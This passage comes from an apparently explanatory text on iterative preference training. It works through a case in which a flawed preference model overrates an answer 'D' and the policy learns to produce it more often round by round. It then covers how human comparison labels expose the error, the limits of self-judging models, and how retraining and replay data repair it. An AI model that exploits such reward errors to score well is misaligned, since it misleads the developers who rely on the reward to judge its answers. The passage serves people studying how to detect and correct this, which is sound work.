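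At the start, a random sample of 1,000 answers contains about one D, so labelling random answers would almost certainly miss the problem. After round 10, a sample of the same size contains about 50. Labelling the answers the preference model scores highest is even more efficient, since by then D would be the best-of-16 choice for more than half of the prompts. Twenty human comparisons of D with ordinary answers are enough to expose the error, because the preference model predicts 18 wins for D and people would give it about four.

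A labeller that changes during training can improve. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the policy judges its own answers, and its agreement with human labels rose from 65% to 80% over the run. But those figures come from human-labelled comparisons collected in advance, so they don't show whether the judge remained accurate on the new kinds of answers the policy had learned to write.

After retraining the preference model, the developer can continue from the current policy or go back to an earlier checkpoint, which is usually quicker. Suppose the corrected model gives D its true 20% chance of winning. At $\eta = 1$, D's odds then shrink by a factor of $e^{0.3}$ per round, so a policy that produces D 5% of the time needs about 13 rounds to return to 0.1%. In DNO, the developer must also relabel or delete the old pairs waiting for replay, or the next iteration will train on the same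 wrong labels.
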